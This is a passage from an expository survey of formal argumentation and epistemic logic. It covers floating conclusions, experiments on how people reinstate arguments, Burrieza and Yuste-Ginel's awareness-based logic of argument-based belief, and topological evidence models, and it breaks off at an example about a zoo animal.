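Horty's other cases also suggest a shared source of error. In one, two spies report that the enemy has left its stronghold. One says that the main column left through the mountains and that the group by the river was a diversion, while the other says the reverse. The enemy may have staged both retreats. In another, two groups of economists predict a downturn, one because of inflation and the other because of deflation, but both use the same model with slightly different settings.

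In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken replies that such cases contain information that the framework leaves out. He agrees that the commander should not trust the spies, but his reason is a further principle that a contradiction between two witnesses undercuts the testimony of both. An agent that accepts this principle as a rule has an undercut against each spy's report. The conclusion that the enemy has left is then no longer floating, because no preferred set supports it. The example therefore shows that the inference to a floating conclusion is defeasible, which does not make it a bad inference. No such undercut applies to Rykkje, because the conflict between his name and his birthplace casts no doubt on the statistics about either. Similarly, a judge who finds two readings of a law equally plausible may not need to choose between them if the defendant is liable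 under both.

This reply could let a defender rescue any pattern of reasoning by proposing a hidden rule whenever the pattern gives a bad result. Horty objects to a similar move, which treats each sibling's letter as two separate claims, one about each parent. There is then a set of conclusions in which you inherit nothing, so the floating conclusion disappears. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", because the choice of how to translate the letters into logic blocks the conclusion, when the logic itself should block it. Prakken accepts that one needs general principles for deciding when to add a rule, and the principle about contradictory witnesses is a good candidate.

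Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, look for such principles in ten examples. They think the floating conclusion is acceptable in four and not in the other six. They propose accepting floating conclusions by default, except when the conflict discredits the sources, as with the spies, or when there is a plausible compromise from which the conclusion does not follow.

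Two of Horty's examples illustrate the second exception. People tend to live where they work, and also where their spouses live. Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse lives in Toronto, so she presumably lives in one of those cities. Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia. The same reasoning would place her in one of these two towns, but she could easily live between them in Washington, DC. Schuster and colleagues add a case in which Anna says a cup is red and Ben says it is yellow. The cup may be orange, so we should not conclude that it has a primary colour, but we can conclude that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue.

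These exceptions also help an agent that uses the grounded extension decide when to accept a rule like the one about Rykkje's nationality. The agent can sensibly accept that someone in Mary's position presumably lives in Toronto or Vancouver, but not that someone in Carol's presumably lives in College Park or Alexandria. It has to come up with the rule on its own, though, whereas an agent that uses preferred sets reaches the floating conclusion automatically, even when it is a bad one.

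The evidence for the list is informal. Schuster and colleagues asked people, mostly academics, for their intuitions, and some changed their minds after hearing an explanation. The most controversial example is another version of the Nixon case, in which Quakers are presumably doves, Republicans are presumably hawks, and doves and hawks are both politically extreme. Many logicians have accepted the conclusion that Nixon was extreme. Horty rejects it, as do Schuster and colleagues, because someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican could well end up a moderate.

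### Do people judge arguments this way?

Psychologists can test some of these rules on people. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one on simple chains of three arguments and one on cases like the forged record. In the first, participants saw an argument, then a second that defeats it, then a third that defeats the second. After each argument, they rated their confidence in the first argument's conclusion on a seven-point scale. One of the six examples follows.

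- The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- The battery has just been changed today, so it is working.
- The garage was closed today, so the battery has not been changed today.

Confidence fell after the second argument and rose after the third, but it stayed significantly below its original level. People therefore restore arguments, as the grounded, preferred and stable sets all require, but only partially.

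The first experiment had only 20 participants. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated it with 130 participants in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, and 103 of them gave complete answers. The average rating was 5.61 for the first argument alone and 5.21 after it was restored, so the recovery was again incomplete.

Two further experiments, each with 130 new participants, tested whether this was caused by how the arguments were presented. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that participants set aside their doubts about the examples until the experimenter raises an objection, and then start to think of other objections. If so, showing all three arguments at once might prevent those doubts, but it produced about the same ratings as showing them in sequence. In the other experiment, participants first read general versions of all the arguments,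 such as that a garage can't change a battery when it is closed. This raised the ratings, but confidence in the restored argument stayed below its original level.

Dung's definitions concern whether to accept an argument, not how confident to be in it, so the incomplete recovery is not strong evidence against them. A rating of 5.21 is still well above the middle of the scale. Some systems that measure acceptance by degrees rank an unattacked argument above a restored one, but Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn against citing the experiments as support for these systems, because other explanations remain possible.

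Participants may also have understood the examples differently from the experimenters. In the car example, the second argument's premise is that somebody changed the battery today, and the third argument concludes that nobody did. If a participant thinks these two claims are equally credible, the second and third arguments defeat each other, and the grounded extension no longer contains the first. Or a participant may think Alex changed the battery at home. Either way, the participant could reasonably be less confident that the car will halt.

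The second experiment by Rahwan and colleagues compares grounded with preferred sets. In one example, the first argument is that Cody does not fly, so Cody can't escape by flying. The counterargument is that Cody is a bird, so Cody flies. Two replies attack the counterargument. One is that Cody is a rabbit, so not a bird, and the other is that Cody is a cat, so not a bird. The replies defeat each other, so the grounded set is empty, but both preferred sets contain the first argument. Participants restored the first argument about as much as in the simple chains, and Rahwan and colleagues conclude that preferred sets describe human judgement better.

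This result supports preferred sets only for favourable cases. A dispute over whether Cody is a rabbit or a cat gives little reason to think that Cody is a bird, because a bird is not a compromise between the two. A harder test would use arguments like the letters about the yacht, where many people seem to reject what the preferred sets support.

Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume compared the definitions on a wider range of frameworks. In their *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2018), preferred sets predicted participants' judgements better than the grounded extension did. Their *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) used twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments, and showed participants the arguments in ordinary language and a diagram of the attacks. The two best predictors this time were the grounded extension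 and CF2, which resembles preferred sets but also lets an agent choose one argument from a circle of three. Some participants seemed to use a simple strategy that matched the grounded extension, and others a more demanding one that mostly matched CF2.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues question whether such findings bear on how people ought to reason, since people also make mistakes. The 2019 result does suggest that ordinary people can work out the grounded extension. That is some reason to recommend it to people who have to weigh eight arguments by hand, but the reason doesn't apply to a computer that can list every preferred set.

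## A logic of belief for an agent who knows only some arguments

An agent can accept an argument only if it has thought of it. ASPIC+ normally includes every argument that the premises and rules allow, and there are infinitely many because a reasoner can always add another strict step. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel instead have the agent evaluate only the arguments in its awareness set, so its beliefs depend on what it has considered as well as on its evidence and rules.

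Awareness comes from epistemic logic, where Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern used it in 1987 to deal with logical omniscience. Roughly, an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel extend the idea from sentences to arguments. Yuste-Ginel's doctoral thesis, *Arguments to believe and beliefs to argue* (2022), describes awareness as a bridge between epistemic logic and formal argumentation.

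They presented their logic in 2020 and revised it in 2021. The revision simplified how arguments are compared, added four ways for the agent's information to change, and included a proof system, which the 2020 paper lacked.

### What the formulas can express

The language contains arguments as well as sentences. Arguments take three forms.

- ⟨φ⟩ is a one-line argument, with the sentence φ as both its only premise and its conclusion.
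- ⟨α₁, …, αₙ ↠ φ⟩ is an argument whose last step is strict and leads from the conclusions of the arguments α₁ to αₙ to φ.
- ⟨α₁, …, αₙ ⇒ φ⟩ is the same, except that the last step is defeasible.

The argument that Harry was born in Bermuda and so is presumably British is written ⟨⟨born⟩ ⇒ british⟩. Formulas start from simple sentences like "born" and "british", which can be combined with "not" and "and". The logic also has six special kinds of formula.

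| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □φ | The agent implicitly believes φ. |
| aware(α) | The agent has considered the argument α. |
| conc(α) = φ | The conclusion of α is φ. |
| strict(α) | α has no defeasible step. |
| undercuts(α, β) | α undercuts the last step of β. |
| wellshap(α) | α is well formed: its strict steps are valid, and the agent accepts the rule behind each defeasible step. |

These formulas can express differences that the possible-worlds model does not capture. The passport clerk accepts both Harry's birthplace and the rule about people born in Bermuda, but has never put them together. If α is the birthplace argument, then □born, wellshap(α) and not-aware(α) are true of her. A colleague who has put them together may consider the same worlds possible, but aware(α) is true of the colleague.

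Arguments can also be about the agent's own beliefs. The traveller who finds no noon train in the timetable and assumes there isn't one uses the argument ⟨⟨not-□train⟩ ⇒ not-train⟩, or "I don't believe there is a noon train, so there presumably isn't one." By principle 5 of KD45, an agent who doesn't believe there is a noon train believes the premise not-□train.

A strict step must be valid in classical propositional logic. Propositional logic cannot analyse "all birds have wings", so Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel write it as a premise about the animal in question, "if it is a bird, it has wings".

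### The six parts of a model

A model represents one agent at one moment. It has six parts.

1. **Possible worlds.** There must be at least one.
2. **Open worlds.** These are the worlds the agent has not ruled out. There must be at least one.
3. **The awareness set.** It contains the arguments that the agent has considered.
4. **Accepted defeasible rules.** An example is the rule from "born" to "british".
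5. **Names for rules.** The name of a rule is a simple sentence meaning that the rule applies. Some rules may have no name.
6. **A valuation.** It specifies the worlds in which each simple sentence is true.

An agent can accept a rule without believing that it applies. Accepting a rule means being willing to use it unless there are good reasons not to. The agent may still consider some worlds possible in which the rule's name is false, just as someone can rely on a timetable while knowing it may contain mistakes.

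The awareness set has almost no structure. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel assume that the agent understands how each argument in the set is built, but the set need not contain an argument's subarguments. The clerk can have considered the birthplace argument without having considered ⟨born⟩. They mention that one could add subarguments automatically, but don't do so, for simplicity. This omission causes some odd results when the agent learns something new.

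Worlds differ only in their valuation, since the awareness set, the rules and their names are the same throughout the model. The agent therefore implicitly believes that it has considered the arguments it has considered, and that it has not considered the others. The clerk can have a belief about an argument she has never thought of because the belief is only implicit, like her belief in the solution to a sudoku she hasn't solved.

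### Four kinds of belief

The simplest kind is implicit belief, written □φ, which holds exactly when φ is true in every open world. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel say that an agent has an explicit basic belief in φ when it implicitly believes φ and has considered the one-line argument ⟨φ⟩. They suggest interpreting the second condition, which concerns awareness, to mean that the agent recognises its own attitude to φ without inference, for instance by looking.

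The agent believes φ on a strict argument α if it has considered α, α is well formed, strict and concludes φ, and the agent implicitly believes every premise. A sudoku solver who works out by a chain of eliminations that a 7 goes in the corner has this kind of belief. An explicit basic belief is the special case in which the argument has a single line.

Argument-based belief takes more work to define, because the agent must also deal with conflicts. An argument enters the agent's argumentation framework if it meets three conditions:

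- the agent has considered it;
- it is well formed;
- the agent implicitly believes all its premises.

The framework also specifies which of these arguments defeat which, by undercutting or by unrestricted rebuttal. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel write B(α, φ) for "the agent believes φ on argument α". This is true exactly when α belongs to the framework's grounded extension and φ is α's conclusion. The formula in the 2020 paper means only that the agent believes φ on some argument, so the 2021 version adds which argument it is.

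This definition uses the support layer to exclude arguments with a premise that the agent does not believe. It also uses that layer to decide some rebuttals, because a defeasible argument cannot defeat a strict one. The dialectic layer supplies the defeats, and the evaluative layer selects the grounded extension. The filter on premises uses only basic beliefs, which avoids a regress between believing and judging arguments.

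The 2020 version had no filter, and the example of the researcher and the survey shows why adding one matters. She suspends judgement on the claim in both versions. But in the 2020 logic, her framework includes the argument that the device is defective and so the data are false, and nothing she has considered defeats it. She therefore believes that the data are false, although she thinks only that the device might be defective. The 2021 logic filters this argument out, so she forms no opinion about the data.

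### Why strict arguments always survive

Every explicit basic belief is an argument-based belief, and so is every belief on a strict argument. Suppose the clerk has considered a well-formed strict argument and believes its premises, so that the argument enters her framework. An undercut must attack a defeasible step, which a strict argument lacks, and a rebuttal succeeds only against a defeasible argument. So nothing can defeat the strict argument, and she accepts it in the first round of working out the grounded extension.

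Any belief based on a strict argument is also an implicit belief, because if the premises are true in every open world, then whatever follows deductively from them is too. *Formal Argumentation and Modal Logic* (Chesñevar, Dix and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to combine the two fields, arranges the four kinds of belief accordingly.

| Kind of belief | It is always also |
|---|---|
| explicit basic belief | a belief on a strict argument |
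| belief on a strict argument | an implicit belief and an argument-based belief |
| implicit belief | none of the others |
| argument-based belief | none of the others |

The last two rows mean that an agent can have an implicit belief without the corresponding argument-based belief, and vice versa. The sudoku solver implicitly believes the solution before having any argument for it. The clerk can believe, on the birthplace argument, that Harry is British while leaving open worlds in which he isn't. This is right for a defeasible conclusion, since she must still be able to consider that she might be wrong. But it means that the open worlds no longer represent everything she believes.

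### Four ways to change the agent's information

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel borrow from dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how information changes, and treat each change as an operation that turns one model into another.

- **Gaining an argument** adds the argument to the awareness set. The agent might read it in a book, hear it from an opponent or work it out alone.
- **Forgetting an argument** removes it from the awareness set.
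- **Accepting a rule** adds the rule to the accepted defeasible rules. A person might learn that birds presumably fly from an ornithologist, or by watching birds.
- **A public announcement** of φ removes every world in which φ is false. It represents news from a completely reliable source.

The logic adds a formula for each change. For example, [α+!]φ means that φ is true after the agent gains the argument α, and [ψ!]φ means that φ is true after ψ is announced.

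An agent can gain or forget any argument at any time, but two other operations have preconditions. An agent can accept a rule only if the rule is consistent and not deductively valid, which are the two conditions on defeasible rules. Somebody can announce φ only if φ is true and the agent leaves open at least one world in which φ is true. Without such a world, the announcement would leave the agent with no open worlds.

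If the precondition of a change fails, any formula about what holds after the change is automatically true. For example, if nobody can truthfully announce that Harry was born elsewhere, it is true both that the clerk would believe he is British after this announcement and that she would believe he isn't. A separate formula means that the change is possible and has the stated result.

### Harry in four worlds

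The clerk starts with one explicit basic belief, that Harry was born in Bermuda. She accepts no defeasible rules and has considered no argument except ⟨born⟩. All four worlds in the model are open.

| World | Born in Bermuda | Parents were aliens | The Bermuda rule applies | Harry is British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ (the real world) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| w₁ | yes | yes | no | no |
| w₂ | yes | no | yes | yes |
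| w₃ | yes | no | no | no |

The Bermuda rule leads from "born" to "british". The exception rule leads from "aliens" to the claim that the Bermuda rule does not apply. The birthplace argument uses the Bermuda rule, and the parents argument, ⟨⟨aliens⟩ ⇒ not-applies⟩, uses the exception rule. The clerk's information changes in five steps.

| Step | Arguments in her framework | Does she believe, on the birthplace argument, that Harry is British? |
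|---|---|---|
| Start | ⟨born⟩ | no |
| 1. She accepts the Bermuda rule. | ⟨born⟩ | no |
| 2. She gains the birthplace argument. | ⟨born⟩, birthplace | yes |
| 3. She hears that Harry's parents were aliens. | ⟨born⟩, birthplace | yes |
| 4. She accepts the exception rule. | ⟨born⟩, birthplace | yes |
| 5. She gains the parents argument. | ⟨born⟩, birthplace, parents | no |

After step 1 the birthplace argument is well formed, but she hasn't considered it. After step 2 she has, and since nothing defeats it, she believes that Harry is British. Step 3 removes w₂ and w₃. She now has all the evidence against the inference, but she keeps her belief because she has not yet connected that evidence with the rule. The parents argument doesn't enter the framework until step 5, when it undercuts the birthplace argument. The grounded extension then contains ⟨born⟩ and the parents argument.

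The steps lead the clerk to the same result in any order, since each changes a different part of the model or adds a different item to the same part. If she had considered the parents argument early on, it would have stayed out of the framework until the announcement gave her its premise. In other cases the order can matter. For example, an announcement that the clerk has never considered a certain argument can be made truthfully only before she considers it.

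If she later forgets the parents argument, she again believes that Harry is British, even though she still implicitly believes that his parents were aliens and still accepts the exception rule. People do this too when they remember a fact but forget what was supposed to follow from it.

In the real world of this example, Harry is British and the Bermuda rule applies to him, despite his parents. The clerk reasoned well from a true premise, but moved from a true belief about Harry's nationality to a false belief about the rule. Any defeasible step carries this risk, and it is not a fault in the logic.

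But the choice of worlds has an unwanted effect. In all four of them, the Bermuda rule applies exactly when Harry is British, so the clerk implicitly believes that if the rule does not apply, he is not British. Suppose she adds this as a premise to the parents argument and concludes, by a strict step, that Harry is not British. The new argument conflicts with the birthplace argument but survives, because the parents argument defeats the birthplace argument. She now believes that Harry is not British, though she has learned only that one reason for thinking him British failed. To prevent this, the model needs eight worlds, in which the parents' status, the rule's applicability and Harry's nationality vary independently. The extra premise is then false in some open world, so the model excludes the argument.

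### What an announcement cannot change

Like the belief about the three students, the clerk's belief about Harry's birthplace can't be corrected, so she can't learn from an announcement that he was born in Lisbon. The other three operations leave the open worlds unchanged. None of the four operations can remove the clerk's implicit belief in a plain fact. Forgetting the one-line argument removes only her explicit belief.

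The agent therefore revises its beliefs about the outside world only in the argument-based part of the logic. Gaining arguments, accepting rules and hearing plain facts add new arguments to the framework without removing old ones.

An agent's beliefs about her own beliefs are an exception. If the traveller's argument relies on the premise that she doesn't believe there is a noon train, she loses that premise when the stationmaster announces one. The argument then drops out of the framework without being defeated.

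An announcement removes worlds but adds nothing to the awareness set, which leads to a stranger result. After the clerk hears that Harry's parents were aliens, she implicitly believes it, but she doesn't explicitly believe it because she has not considered ⟨aliens⟩. She still doesn't explicitly believe it at the end of the example, even though she is using it as a premise.

This can make an agent's beliefs conflict with her information. Suppose the real world is w₁, where Harry is not British. The clerk has completed steps 1 and 2, and a completely reliable source tells her that he is not British. He is now not British in any world that remains open. But her framework still contains only ⟨born⟩ and the birthplace argument, so she still believes that he is British. The remedy is for her to gain the argument ⟨not-british⟩ when she hears the news. This argument is strict, so it defeats the birthplace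 argument. Anyone who uses the logic to represent an attentive listener should treat hearing a sentence as both ruling out worlds and gaining the corresponding argument.

### The proof system

The 2021 paper gives five groups of axioms and two rules of inference, and Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel prove that the system is sound and complete for the language without B. Soundness means that whatever the system proves is true in every model. Completeness means that if a formula is true in every model that makes certain premises true, the system can derive it from those premises.

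- The laws of propositional logic and KD45 govern implicit belief.
- Introspection axioms ensure that the agent has correct implicit beliefs about which arguments it has considered, which are well formed and which undercut which.
- Further axioms read an argument's conclusion, and whether it is strict, directly from its form.
- Axioms for well-formed arguments build them up step by step from one-line arguments.
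- Axioms for undercuts ensure, for example, that no rule has two names and that no argument undercuts a strict step.

The usual way to prove completeness is to build one model from the consistent sets of formulas. This doesn't work directly here, because a model has only one awareness set, while different consistent sets describe agents who have considered different arguments. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel therefore build the model in a wider class, where the awareness set, rules and names may vary between worlds, but not between a world and the worlds accessible from it. Then they pick the world they need and discard every world that cannot be reached from it. The remaining worlds agree on awareness, rules and names, so they form an ordinary model, and the same formulas are true at them as before.

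The 2020 version required the awareness set to be finite, and the 2021 version drops this restriction. Completeness for infinite sets of premises explains this small change. Consider an infinite list of sentences, each meaning that the agent has considered a different one-line argument. No contradiction follows from any finite part of the list, but no agent with a finite awareness set could make the whole list true. The 2021 version doesn't require any agent to consider infinitely many arguments, but it allows agents who do, even though the logic is meant for agents with limited resources.

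For the four kinds of change, the proof uses reduction axioms, which translate any formula about the result of a change into a formula about the situation before it. For example, for plain facts p and q, "after an announcement of p, the agent implicitly believes q" becomes "if p is true and the agent leaves p open, then the agent implicitly believes that if p then q". Repeating these translations eliminates every mention of change, so the original system can then be used.

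An agent may have considered the argument ⟨p⟩ but not ⟨not-not-p⟩, so replacing a sentence with an equivalent one can change whether a formula is true. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel therefore forbid replacement inside the formulas about awareness, conclusions, well-formedness and undercutting.

### The missing axioms for B

Neither theorem covers the formula B(α, φ), and Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel say that finding axioms for it, "if possible", is an urgent task. A reader can therefore check the final results about Harry by working out the grounded extension in the model, but cannot derive them in the proof system.

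Some axioms are easy to find. If an agent believes φ on α, it has considered α, α is well formed and has conclusion φ, and the agent implicitly believes the premises. Every belief on a strict argument is an argument-based belief. An agent that believes φ on α also implicitly believes that it does, since the framework is the same from every world. These axioms don't provide a way to tell which defeasible arguments survive.

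The 2020 paper explains why the original language cannot define argument-based belief: a definition would have to refer to all the agent's arguments, and to sets of them, which the language has no means of doing. A simple argument confirms this and also shows how much one can expect from new axioms. Take the following infinite list of premises about the clerk:

- she has considered the birthplace argument, it is well formed, and she implicitly believes its premise;
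- for every other argument, a separate sentence meaning that she has not considered it.

If all of these are true, the birthplace argument is the only argument in her framework. Nothing defeats it, so it follows that she believes, on the basis of this argument, that Harry is British. But a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the premises. Since infinitely many arguments could defeat the birthplace argument, any finite set of premises leaves some of them possible. The conclusion therefore does not follow from any finite set of the premises, and no sound system with finite proofs can derive it.

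The 2021 system derives everything that follows from an infinite set of premises, so no formula of its language can mean the same as B. No axiomatisation of B with ordinary finite proofs can be complete in this strong sense. The argument does not rule out a system that meets the weaker goal of proving every formula containing B that is true in all models.

The gap still seems open. Chesñevar and colleagues, who include Yuste-Ginel, restate the logic in their 2025 survey and define when B is true, but give no axioms for it.

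A related logic does have a complete set of axioms. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017), by Chenwei Shi, Sonja Smets and Fernando Velázquez-Quesada, gives them for grounded belief, the counterpart of argument-based belief in models where an argument is a set of possible worlds. Its belief formula means only that the agent believes φ, and does not mention an argument. The paper shows that each of its models makes the same belief formulas true as a simpler model that directly lists the propositions the agent believes. Logicians already had a complete system for the simpler models, so the axioms don't need to mention individual arguments.

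Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel acknowledge this advantage but note that, in their own approach, formulas can refer to particular arguments and the agent's argument-based beliefs avoid logical omniscience entirely. In the 2017 logic, an agent that believes a sentence still believes every sentence equivalent to it, however complex.

### Guessing which rules somebody accepts

A conference abstract by Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel (2021), in *Formal argumentation and epistemic logic*, describes how argumentation gives epistemic logic an account of belief based on arguments, and how epistemic logic gives argumentation a way to represent what people know about each other's arguments. Much of Yuste-Ginel's later work uses epistemic logic in this way.

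In the models of this kind that Chesñevar and colleagues describe, each possible world has its own set of arguments and specifies which of them each agent has considered. In one of their examples, an agent has considered arguments a, b and c, but a second agent believes that the first has considered only a and b. In a debate, a mistake like this could leave a speaker unprepared for an objection. The logic of the passport clerk cannot represent such a mistake because it has only one agent with one awareness set. But the arguments in these multi-agent models have no premises or steps.

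*Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, by Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, brings back the premises and inference steps of arguments. It studies ASPIC+ systems in which some rules or premises are uncertain, for instance because a speaker does not know which rules an opponent accepts. Each way of settling the uncertainty produces an ordinary argumentation framework, called a completion.

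Suppose a lawyer knows that the clerk believes Harry was born in Bermuda to alien parents, but does not know whether she accepts the Bermuda rule or the exception rule. The lawyer's partial knowledge then has four completions, in which the clerk accepts both rules, only the Bermuda rule, only the exception rule, or neither.

| Rules the clerk accepts | What she concludes by defeasible steps |
|---|---|
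| neither | nothing |
| only the Bermuda rule | Harry is British |
| only the exception rule | the Bermuda rule does not apply |
| both | the Bermuda rule does not apply |

A lawyer who wants the clerk to stop believing that Harry is British needs to mention the exception rule only in the second case.

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel show that a plain list of the arguments the clerk may or may not have, with no mention of rules, loses information. Suppose she might accept the Bermuda rule, and that anyone who concludes that Harry is British can take the strict step to "British or Portuguese". In ASPIC+ she then has both the argument that Harry is British and the argument that he is British or Portuguese, or she has neither. A list that treats the two arguments as separately uncertain also includes the cases in which she has just one, unless we add conditions such as "if she has this argument, she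 has that one".

A list that allows every kind of condition can represent more than uncertain rules can. For example, it can include the condition that the clerk has at most one of two arguments. Uncertain rules cannot produce this pattern, because if she might accept the rules for one argument and might accept the rules for the other, she might accept them all. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel also prove that uncertain rules can represent strictly more than uncertain premises.

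These results compare the sets of frameworks that each method can generate, so they hold whichever kind of extension the reasoner uses afterwards. They also assume that a person has every argument their premises and rules allow, an assumption Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel dropped. The lawyer's table is right only if the clerk has combined each rule with the facts. A clerk who accepts both rules but has never considered the parents argument would still believe that Harry is British, and the lawyer would have to guess her awareness set as well as her rules.

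## Models that leave out an argument's inner steps

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel write out every premise and step of an argument, which lets them define exactly where an objection applies. However, nobody seems to have found axioms for the resulting notion of belief. Other logicians leave the steps out. Some follow Dung in treating an argument as a point with no internal structure, and add only a record of which possible worlds it favours. Others identify an argument with a set of possible worlds, so that only the worlds it rules out and the other arguments it defeats matter.

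### Arguments as points

Dung's frameworks do not specify what an argument's conclusion is, so on their own they cannot determine what an agent should believe. Grossi and van der Hoek (2014), in *Justified Beliefs by Justified Arguments*, add this information by joining a framework to the possible-worlds model of belief. Their model has a set of worlds, some of which the agent leaves open, and a set of arguments, some of which defeat others. A support relation connects arguments to worlds. An argument supports a world if it is a ground for that world or makes it more likely.

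In their example, the BBC forecasts sunshine for London and CNN forecasts rain. The model has two worlds, one sunny and one rainy, and two arguments that defeat each other. The agent considers only the sunny world possible.

| | Sunny world (open) | Rainy world |
|---|---|---|
| BBC argument (endorsed) | supports it | does not support it |
| CNN argument | does not support it | supports it |

In their logic, every formula is true or false at a cell of such a table, which pairs a world with an argument. "The sun is shining" depends only on the world (the column), "the BBC is the source" depends only on the argument (the row), and support depends on both. This lets Grossi and van der Hoek distinguish three kinds of belief in a proposition P. All three include the usual requirement that P be true in every open world.

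- The agent has a supported belief in P if some argument supports each open world.
- It has an endorsed belief in P if some argument that it endorses supports each open world.
- It has a justified belief in P if the endorsed arguments that do this also have a further property, such as belonging to a conflict-free or a stable set.

The agent in the example has all three kinds of belief that the sun is shining. The set containing only the BBC argument is conflict-free, and it is stable because it defeats the CNN argument. An earlier draft, *No Belief without Reason*, treats its title as a motto and expresses it as a formula, which is true when an endorsed argument supports every open world.

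Grossi and van der Hoek give the logic complete axioms by combining two simpler logics, one for belief and one for defeat, and adding axioms that connect them. One of the connecting axioms allows swapping the order of "there is an open world" and "there is an argument that defeats this one". The logic is also decidable, so a computer can work out whether a given formula is true in every model.

Oddly, though, the support condition in all three notions requires only that the arguments cover the open worlds, not that they favour P. If today is Tuesday in every open world, a weather forecast can therefore give the agent a supported belief that today is Tuesday. If the agent also leaves open a world in which it snows, and no argument supports that world, it has no supported beliefs at all, not even that it is not raining. It also has no supported belief that it lacks them, so principle 5 of KD45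 fails. Grossi and van der Hoek prove that the principle fails only when some open world has no support.

They also point out that in their model, an argument can support a set of worlds only by supporting each world in it. Suppose an expert argues that the record of Harry's parents is a forgery, based on the paper it is written on. This is a reason to think the clerk or the clerk's brother forged it, but it is hardly a reason to think the clerk did, or that the brother did. The model can't represent this reason without treating it as support for each possibility.

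Another limitation is that the set of open worlds is part of the model from the start, so the arguments sort the agent's beliefs but do not produce them. If the agent endorsed the BBC argument but left open only the rainy world, its belief in rain would count as supported and not as endorsed, and the model would give it no reason to change its mind. By contrast, an agent that believed only what the grounded extension supports would have no opinion about the weather, since the two forecasts defeat each other. Grossi and van der Hoek's logic is therefore more useful for checking beliefs an agent already has than for working out which beliefs to have. Li and Wáng (2020) also base a logic of knowledge and belief on arguments without internal structure.

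### Evidence as sets of worlds

In 2011 Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit proposed a model that starts from evidence, where each piece of evidence is a set of possible worlds. If a colleague tells you that an animal can fly, your evidence is the set of worlds in which it can. This set need not contain the real world, because your colleague may be wrong, and two pieces of evidence may have no world in common. The model requires only that the set of all worlds always counts as evidence and that the empty set never does, because a contradiction is not evidence for anything.

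To form beliefs, the agent groups together pieces of evidence that are compatible, meaning that any finite number of pieces in a group have a world in common. It makes each group as large as possible and finds the worlds that all the pieces in the group share. It believes whatever is true in all these worlds, whichever group they come from.

This works well as long as there are finitely many worlds. But suppose an agent has infinitely many reports about the number of grains of sand on a beach: at least one, at least two, at least three, and so on. Any finite number of these reports fit together, so they all belong to one group. No number satisfies all of them, so the group leaves no worlds. With no worlds left, every proposition is trivially true in all of them, so the agent believes everything, including contradictions.

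Alexandru Baltag, Nick Bezhanishvili, Aybüke Özgün and Sonja Smets repaired the definition in 2016 by letting the agent intersect only finitely many pieces of evidence at a time, which amounts to trusting all of them. The agent can then take the union of any number of the resulting sets, which amounts to claiming only that at least one is right. The sets it can reach this way, together with the empty set, form a topology, and the non-empty ones are the agent's arguments. An argument supports a proposition if the proposition is true in every world the argument contains.

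The agent has an evidence-based belief in P if it can strengthen every argument into one that supports P. Strengthening an argument means replacing it with a smaller non-empty set from the topology. Equivalently, and more easily checked, some argument for P shares a world with every other argument. In the beach example, the agent believes that there are at least a thousand grains of sand, because the argument for this is compatible with every other argument. It does not believe a contradiction, because no argument supports one.

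### Letting some arguments win

Under evidence-based belief, you do not believe P if any argument is incompatible with all your arguments for P, however bad that argument is. Shi (2018) illustrates the problem in *Reason to Believe* with an old Chinese story. Confucius meets two children, one of whom argues that the sun is nearer at dawn because it looks bigger then. The other argues that it is nearer at noon because it is hotter then. Confucius cannot tell them who is right. Shi then imagines a modern astronomer who reads the story and has a scientific argument that defeats both children's arguments. If she counts what the children say as evidence, she is still as undecided as Confucius by the test for evidence-based belief.

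*Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* therefore adds a relation between the sets in the topology. The paper calls this relation "attack", but it functions as defeat because it specifies which side prevails.

 The relation must satisfy three conditions.

1. Two sets have no world in common exactly when at least one of them defeats the other.
2. If an argument defeats a set, it also defeats every smaller set in the topology that lies inside it.
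3. Every non-empty set defeats the empty set, which defeats no non-empty set.

Condition 1 allows two conflicting sets to defeat each other, or only one to defeat the other. Condition 3 means that nothing defeats the set of all worlds, since only the empty set conflicts with it. The grounded extension therefore always contains the set of all worlds.

Condition 2 reflects the idea that a more specific claim is easier to defeat. It makes sense only if the set for a claim stands for everything the agent has in favour of that claim, so an argument in these models is closer to the whole case for a claim than to a single line of reasoning. Suppose a rumour dates a letter to the 1640s, a signed receipt dates it to 1643, and a chronicle dates it to the 1650s. Under Condition 2, if the chronicle defeats the set for the 1640s, it must also defeat the set for 1643. This would look wrong if the set for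 the 1640s stood only for the rumour, since the receipt is better evidence. But the receipt is evidence for the 1640s too, so the chronicle should defeat that set only if it outweighs the receipt.

The agent has a grounded belief in P if the grounded extension contains a set of worlds in which P is always true. Suppose the astronomer's argument defeats both children's arguments and the weaker claim that one of the children is right. Then nothing defeats her argument, so it belongs to the grounded extension, and she can now believe her own answer.

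Every evidence-based belief is also a grounded belief, because it rests on an argument that is compatible with all the others, and by condition 1 nothing defeats such an argument. The two notions coincide if every conflict between non-empty sets is a draw. Grounded beliefs that are not evidence-based therefore come only from conflicts that one side wins.

### Tom and the zoo

The paper's main example is about a new animal at the zoo in Tom's town. Some of Tom's colleagues tell him it is a penguin, some a pterosaur, and some a bat. Two others, whom he really trusts, tell him that it can fly and is not a mammal. If both are right, it must be a pterosaur, but Tom finds it hard to imagine a living pterosaur.

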